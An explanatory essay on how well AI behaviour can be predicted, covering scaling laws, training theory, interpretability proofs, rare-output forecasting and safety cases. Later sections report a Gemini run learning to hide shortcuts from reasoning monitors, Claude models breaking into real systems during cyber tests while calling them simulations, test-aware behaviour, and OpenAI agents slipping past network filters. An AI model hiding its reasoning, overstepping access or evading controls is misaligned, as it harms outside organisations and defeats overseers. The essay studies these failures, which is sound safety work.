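The two fits predict nearly the same loss for a model of the size Hoffmann and colleagues built. For a model ten times as large, trained on ten times the data, the original fit predicts a loss below the minimum possible at any size under the refit. Besiroglu and colleagues also found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

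Careful extrapolation can still work very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with the same recipe and at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. A new architecture or better data changes the coefficients of the formula used to extrapolate, and the size of the change may depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and 4 times as efficient in large ones. An engineer who fitted the formula to the small runs would badly underestimate the large model's performance.

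Training recipes change quickly. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and one of the discoverers of scaling laws. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the same held-out code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Anyone who had used the earlier trend to forecast the next year's models would have underestimated the annual fall in loss by a factor of about seven. This does not refute any scaling law, because the trend was fitted to time and not to model size or data.

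Even an exact forecast of loss would say little about safety. Suppose a dangerous action depends on one token in a million, and a change in training raises the model's probability of choosing the dangerous token there from 1 to 99 per cent. If the safe token is the right one, the average loss rises by

10⁻⁶ · ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 0.000005,

which nobody would notice in a loss of about 2.

The formula also covers only pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

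Loss may still be useful for safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits on loss and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Companies could comply and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Such a limit would control how fast capabilities grow, but it would not let anyone predict what a model just below the limit does.

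### What theory can derive about training

Scaling laws start from measurements. Theorists of deep learning try to start from the update rule, and in simple networks they can solve it completely. Take a network with two weights in a row, so that its output is w₂·w₁·x, and train it to produce s·x. If the weights start out equal and training moves in very small steps, their product p follows

dp/dt = 2·p·(s − p).

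Starting from p = 0.001, the network gets halfway to a strong pattern with s = 2 at time 1.9, and halfway to a weak one with s = 0.5 at time 6.2. Larger networks without nonlinear units behave similarly under suitable conditions, learning the strongest patterns in their data first. This is a law of motion, and experiments confirm its prediction.

Realistic networks are nonlinear, so theorists study simplifications that appear as layers become infinitely wide. There are two different limits, depending on how the designer scales the network's output. If the final weights shrink as 1/√n, where n is the width, each weight barely moves during training. The network then acts as a linear function of its weights, and mathematicians can predict its average error on new data. But its internal representations barely change either, so unlike practical networks, it cannot learn new features of its data.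 Shrinking the final weights as 1/n lets the network learn features but makes the mathematics much harder.

The second limit has produced the best practical result, the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which specifies how the learning rate should change with width. A hidden unit adds up n inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a weight. At the start the weights are random and of size 1/√n, so most of the terms cancel and the sum is about √n·(1/√n) = 1. Training moves each weight in a direction that depends on its input, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a common update rule, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, which changes the sum by about η·n. To keep this change the same at every width, η must be proportional to 1/n. A network with hidden layers 8,192 units wide therefore needs 1/32 of the learning rate that works at 256.

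*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used μP to carry settings tuned on a 40-million-weight model over to one with 6.7 billion weights. The large model did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7 per cent as much compute as training it. μP is the closest thing in this section to a hand-specified model in the control engineer's sense, because it is derived from structure and holds at sizes where nobody has taken measurements.

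However, it predicts good settings rather than good behaviour. How to scale depth is also less settled than how to scale width. Simon and colleagues describe two ways of scaling very deep networks that lead to qualitatively different solutions in realistic architectures, and they do not yet know which is more important.

They expect such results to grow into a "learning mechanics" that could put AI safety work on rigorous foundations. The theory they have in mind mostly describes coarse statistics, and favours accurate predictions of averages over guaranteed worst-case bounds. They compare it to the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas without following any molecule. That is enough for a boiler, because no single molecule can burst the wall. But an AI agent with access to computer systems can do serious damage with one unusual action, so the average is the wrong quantity to predict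 for many of its risks.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can learn little about a model's behaviour from the update rule alone, as an accident at Google shows. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer watching only the first figure would have thought the penalty was working.

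A model with two variables explains the direction of the change. Let s be the fraction of tasks on which the AI takes a shortcut, and m the fraction of those shortcuts that it discusses. Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward r and discussing it costs c. The average reward from shortcuts is

r·s − c·s·m.

Reducing m, the share of its shortcuts that the AI discusses, always raises its overall reward, so training pushes the AI to stop discussing its shortcuts. Reducing s, the rate of shortcuts, raises the overall reward only while m is greater than r/c, where r is the reward for a shortcut and c is the penalty for a shortcut the AI discusses. If the penalty is twice the reward for a shortcut, then once the AI discusses fewer than half its shortcuts, further training makes shortcuts more common.

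So the direction of the effect was predictable, and Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The size of the effect was not predictable because, in the terms of the X-15 section, the adaptation law was known but not the plant it acted on. Predicting 36.4 per cent would require knowing how easily this network's weights can change one behaviour without the other, and no theory of training provides that.

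### Language models as control systems

Control theorists have tried describing the trained model instead of its training. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023) treat the existing text as the state and tokens added to the prompt as the control input, and ask which outputs a short input can produce. For passages from Wikipedia, they could make the true next token the model's top prediction more than 97 per cent of the time by adding ten tokens or fewer. They could do the same for any of the 75 tokens the model had ranked most likely at least 85 per cent of the time. Short prompts could also make some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

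The mathematical result is a limit, calculated from the weights, on what one self-attention layer can output. Attention lets a model combine information from different places in a text. The evidence for whole models is experimental, and it is discouraging for safety because an attacker who controls a few tokens can strongly influence what comes next.

Other researchers have applied barrier functions to text, with negative values again marking the unsafe states. In *CBF-LLM* (2024), Miyaoka and Inoue place a filter between a language model and its output. For every candidate token, the filter calculates the barrier h for the text with that token added. It keeps the token only if

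h(new text) ≥ κ·h(present text),

with κ between 0 and 1. If h is now 0.8 and κ is 0.5, a token that lowers h to 0.6 is allowed and one that lowers it to 0.3 is not.

The advantage of this filter over the ones on drones is that it does not have to predict the next state, because the result of adding a token to a text is known exactly. All the uncertainty is in h, the score from a smaller language model trained to classify text. The condition guarantees that this score stays positive, but whether the text is harmless depends on the classifier, and therefore on the examples that people labelled to train it.

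Checking one token at a time also misses conversations that become dangerous gradually. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, model a whole dialogue, with the user's messages as inputs. One network extracts a list of numbers from the conversation to serve as the state, and another learns how the state changes from one message to the next. Harm labels again define the unsafe set. Their filter depends on data in the same way as the robots' filters learned from camera images, with the added difficulty that the "disturbance" is a person who may be trying to defeat it.

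None of these papers identifies laws for text equivalent to Newton's laws for motion. The exact state is far too large for a reachability calculation, and the compressed state is learned. Once an agent runs commands on other computers, even the exact state no longer contains everything that determines what happens next.

### Proofs from a reverse-engineered mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights implement, could describe a network both briefly and exactly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to output the largest of a few numbers. The main version took four numbers, each with 64 possible values.

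One proof of accuracy runs the network on all 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works, but it would be infeasible for a real language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

The researchers looked inside and found a simple mechanism. The network gives larger numbers higher attention scores, then copies the number that gets most of the attention. A proof can use this to handle many inputs at once. If the largest number's score exceeds the other three by at least g, its share of the attention is at least

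1/(1 + 3·e^(−g)).

With g = 5 that is 98 per cent, and the other numbers can hardly affect the output. With g = 1 it is only 48 per cent, so the proof has to examine more closely how the copying works. Because the score depends on the last number in the list and the number being scored, a proof can go through combinations of the last number, the largest and one competitor. There are 64³ of these, or about 262,000, which is a sixty-fourth of the brute-force count. The reduction grows rapidly with longer lists.

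Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained networks. Each strategy is a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, together with a proof that the bound always holds. Proof length is the amount of computation the program needs. Some longer proofs got fairly close to the true accuracy, while shorter ones that replaced the network's matrices with simple approximations guaranteed considerably less. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful account of the network's mechanism gave better bounds.

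The difficulty was the remainder, the small part of each matrix that the explanation leaves out. It looks like noise, but a proof has to cover the worst case. Suppose a million leftover terms each have a size of 0.001. If they are independent and random, they nearly cancel and their total is about 1, but a proof must allow for a total of 1,000. μP depends on the same difference between √n and n, which is why a theory of averages does not provide a guarantee. The errors also compound from one step of the calculation to the next.

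Later work extended the method to networks with nonlinear layers, which Gross and colleagues had left out. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied a network that adds numbers as a clock does. They found that its hidden units approximate an integral, each contributing the area of a rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the layer's behaviour without trying every input. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. Explanations that earlier researchers had published for the same task had seemed convincing but gave no useful bound, which is a good reason to try to turn explanations into proofs.

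All of these tasks have a short list of inputs and an exact definition of the right answer. Nobody has either for a chatbot.

A compromise is to give up the proof and estimate how often a rare output occurs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two ways of doing this in small transformers. One searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that search. The other extrapolates from the statistics of the network's internal values. Both did better than random testing, but the search did better than the extrapolation from internal values.

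### How readable are the neurons?

Interpretability researchers long thought that large models would resist this kind of analysis, because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such evidence. The cat and car neuron, for example, detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

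Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and calls the figures preliminary because they depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata also calls the argument a working hypothesis.

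Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the claim more testable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used AI agents to write a description of each neuron they studied in another Qwen model. A separate AI model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. Even with that accuracy, most predictions that a neuron will fire can be wrong if it rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are right 95 per cent of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, only about one in 50 predictions that it will fire would be correct.

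Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the model's specialised layers, which raised the loss by 2.9 per cent, an effect they call modest. In either version of the scaling formula above, a 70-billion-weight model would have to shrink to less than a quarter of its size for its loss to rise that much. Qwen has a different recipe, so the comparison is rough. Still, a safety argument could not ignore those weak activations, whatever they do.

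Many activations also remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), reports the same test on 23 open models with the same limit on loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, so an explanation of a single prediction has more parts in a larger model.

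Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from delight to disbelief. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. This estimate and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because it is possible to know what makes a neuron fire without knowing what thousands of neurons do together.

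Descriptions of neurons do have safety uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped them find hidden behaviours in altered models. Most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it, which behavioural tests alone could easily miss. These techniques can find problems in a particular model, but they give no bound on the problems that remain.

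### From complete explanation to monitoring

The two best-known company interpretability teams no longer treat complete explanation as their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where the team can measure its progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months.

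Lindsey's explanation is partly that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and partly that the need is urgent. Claude models have broken into real systems, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model at the time. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the written reasoning miss more. Work on tools that translate internal activity into text has made better progress than work on complete explanations. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

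This is a decision about where to spend effort. It means Anthropic is not counting on a complete explanation to make its next few generations of models safe, but it doesn't show that such an explanation is impossible.

### Is an adequate theory on its way?

The best argument for optimism starts with researchers' access to neural networks. They can record every activation in a network, stop the computation, change one value and run it again, which no physicist can do with the particles in a gas. Theory has often come after the machine, as thermodynamics came after the steam engine. μP shows that a derivation from a network's structure can still hold when the network is more than a hundred times larger. AI agents can now write and test so many descriptions of neurons that people would need lifetimes to do the same, and AI is getting much better at finding proofs. A safety theory also wouldn't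 have to explain everything a model has learned. Bounding a few dangerous behaviours might require understanding only a small part of the mechanism, just as control engineers never needed to follow each molecule of air around a wing.

However, a language model's weights reflect the particular data it learned from, whereas air is the same everywhere. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no simple description of these data has yet been found. A theory of the update rule can therefore be correct and still leave out most of what determines how a model behaves, as Google's accident illustrates. Identifying the dangerous part of the mechanism may not help much either, because a model can use ordinary knowledge of programming or chemistry to do harm. The theories that work best predict averages, on the assumption that small unexplained effects cancel. An attacker looks for inputs where they don't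 cancel, and optimisation during training may find such cases without anyone intending it.

The evidence so far favours the pessimists on guarantees and the optimists on useful predictions. A theory of training could quite soon pass a test that falls between the two. Before a run like Google's, developers could give theorists the weights and the planned penalty, and ask them to predict how often the trained model will take a shortcut without mentioning it. A forecast near 36 per cent, with an honest error range, would be the first sign of known dynamics for a behaviour that matters to safety.

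## Frontier AI safety cases and the 2026 test-environment failures

AI companies can't wait for such a theory before deciding whether to train and release each new model. Several now want to base these decisions on safety cases, which Waymo already uses for its software releases. Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics argued that companies could follow every design rule without examining whether their systems were safe. In a safety case, a company has to argue directly that its system is safe.

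### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four components of a safety case. The scope defines the system, its safeguards and the conditions of use. The objective defines what counts as safe enough. The arguments are claims that together imply the objective is met, and the evidence supports each claim. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise.

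One example is a model that anyone can use through a free account. The objective is to keep the probability that it causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. The developer instead argues that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts choose red lines, which are abilities the model must not have, and evaluators test for each one. The claimed probability is therefore only as reliable as the experts' choice of red lines and the tests for them.

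The illustration also includes a buffer for improvements after the tests, such as a year of better prompts and surrounding software. Once the model improves beyond the buffer, the developer must write a new case. The buffer serves the same purpose as a robustness margin, but developers have to forecast its size because they have no equations for calculating it.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a safety case like this would be enough. They add that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous models, and that critics in other industries think safety cases can create false confidence.

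Interest in safety cases has still grown quickly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, and that Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

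### Which claims rest on design

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the measures at each stage. They fall into four layers: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. Some of the claims behind these layers concern parts that people designed, and others are estimates of how a neural network will behave.

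| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Training runs have no connection to the internet | Design: restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a boundary around the whole network |
| The model can use only certain files and tools | Design: permissions |
| Output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order | Design: a central system that controls all research models |
| Staff will find out if the model gets past a boundary | Both: OpenAI monitors all output from frontier models in research, but a monitor can miss things |
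| Classifiers will block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Estimate: their performance on examples |
| The model will not try to get around its restrictions | Estimate: behaviour in tests and in replayed coding sessions |

Engineers can check the designed parts by inspecting them and running drills. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system, which also stops the models' output if the system itself fails. The halt does not depend on the programs that individual researchers write. But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so they do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide.

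OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When staff start using a model for their work, it gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. The estimates therefore become more important as the model gains more ways to do damage.

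### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

The simplest way to estimate how often a model gives dangerous answers is to count them in a test. If all 1,000 answers in a test are safe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the rate of dangerous ones. Deployed models answer billions of queries a day, so a rate at this limit would still produce millions of dangerous answers.

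*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by estimating how often it produces a dangerous answer. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so a query that the model usually refuses might get dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls this fraction the query's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by asking the same question many times, or calculate the probability of a particular dangerous answer from the model's token probabilities.

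Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues forecast it with

−ln Q(n) = C/n^k,

where C and k are positive numbers fitted to the ten highest-scoring test queries. The shape of the formula comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that also helps engineers to predict the largest flood in a century from shorter records. The forecast is therefore a grey-box model.

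Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0045 per cent, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.67 per cent. The quantity −ln Q has then fallen from 10 to 5. If it halves again with each further factor of ten, it reaches 1.25 at one query in 100,000, and

Q(100,000) = e^(−1.25) ≈ 29 per cent.

A test of 1,000 queries that produced no dangerous answers could still lead to a forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will succeed more than a quarter of the time. The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the value for one query in 1,000 were 0.25 per cent instead of 0.67 per cent, the forecast would fall to about 12 per cent.

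Low probabilities can also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries. But the average error over all settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts were very far off.

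The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability of useful instructions. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but real attackers learn from failed attempts and share the prompts that work, so their queries will change. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover six powers of ten, twice the longest range that Jones and colleagues report.

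### When a model can tell it is being tested

Test queries can match real ones and still give the wrong answer if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Let r be the share of tests that it recognises. Let q be the rate of harmful behaviour when it takes the situation to be real, and q′ the rate when it takes it to be a test. The measured rate is then

(1 − r)·q + r·q′.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, both in deployment and in tests it doesn't recognise, and that it recognises 90 per cent of tests. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, developers will measure a rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. But a model might also act more recklessly in a test it recognises, because it expects no real harm. If it misbehaves in 30 per cent of those tests, developers will measure about 27 per cent and greatly overestimate the danger. More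 tests of the same kind would not correct either error.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test, as several Claude models appeared to do in 2026.

### Four Claude tests connected to the internet

Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs cybersecurity exercises in which the model must retrieve a secret from a target in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during three of these exercises. Anthropic's September assessment added a fourth case.

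In all four, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environments, all built by one outside partner, were connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions also did not define which systems the model was allowed to attack. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to released versions.

The models' own judgement did not reliably compensate for the missing boundary. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed. Researchers reran the model from points in the record with stronger signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

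Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it detected that its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns, so stopping may have been luck.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and had been willing to risk harm to complete it. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercises.

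The layers of protection, like the two inertial units on Ariane 5, were not independent. The mistaken belief that the tests were isolated made it seem safe to run them without other safeguards, and was also written into the models' instructions. When Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated.

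Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, though Anthropic has since added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

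If these rates held in real use, a model's restraint would add little protection when the boundary around it is faulty. If one test environment in 1,000 had an accidental internet connection and posed a similar temptation, harm would follow in one run in 1,250 with the older model and one in about 3,300 with the newer ones. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real situations.

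Anthropic has also strengthened its monitoring and test environments, and set requirements for partners that run models without cyber safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that can block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating the incidents. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed the fourth case. A later search of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe.

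Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the UK AI Security Institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident did not involve a faulty boundary.

### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced in August more secure research environments and more monitoring of models' reasoning. The company had also paused some training for two weeks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the changes included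 tighter limits on network access and permissions.

On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet again while working on a search task that used a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI's safety case for the run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false because the network filter had a gap, which the agent used to send questions to a public chatbot.

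The second assumption was true. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If staff had ordered a halt when the alert was acknowledged, and the later 35-second limit had applied, the agent would have stopped within about 16 minutes of the first successful question.

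Two designed parts, the filter and the automatic stop, failed. The agent's training did not keep it from using the gap, and the monitor's warning could not end the run by itself. The safety case was still useful because it let OpenAI identify the false assumption within days.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, abandoned training the model involved, and blocked the connection in two independent layers. In October, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company had also decided to stop giving frontier models any internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) interpreted the September escape as evidence that the August improvements had been insufficient.

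### How much weight can a boundary bear?

OpenAI's current policy for research relies mainly on designed boundaries. Some politicians also favour designed controls. California's governor has ordered officials to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models and check regularly that it works, and a bill in the US Congress would let the homeland security secretary order the shutdown of a dangerous system.

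A boundary can protect people even when no one knows what the model intends, which is the best reason for this view. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. No working barrier was in place, so the incidents are not evidence that strong models can defeat good isolation.

Anthropic argues that secure infrastructure will only ever be one of several necessary layers of protection, and that Claude should behave well when the others fail. OpenAI similarly concluded from the Hugging Face incident that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models. Stan reports that experts also doubt a kill switch would be enough, because large models run across many data centres, some of which their developer may not control.

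The evidence from OpenAI supports this concern. Even if a network filter stays the same, a more capable model can find gaps that the filter's designers and earlier models missed. OpenAI now tests its boundaries by having groups of its strongest models try to break through them. This should find more gaps than human testers would alone, though the next model may be better at finding them than the models that did the testing.

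Developers who rely on a model's behaviour have to judge it from imperfect evidence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in August that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Within weeks, the company had concluded that its tests had missed serious misbehaviour in Mythos 5. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has warned that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its motives, which limits what monitors can learn from it.

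Stronger isolation can reduce this reliance during training, when a model can learn from a stored copy of the web. It helps much less once people want the model to send messages, change software or use live websites. The UK institute's test gave the model that kind of access, and no network filter could have distinguished every authorised action from an unauthorised one.
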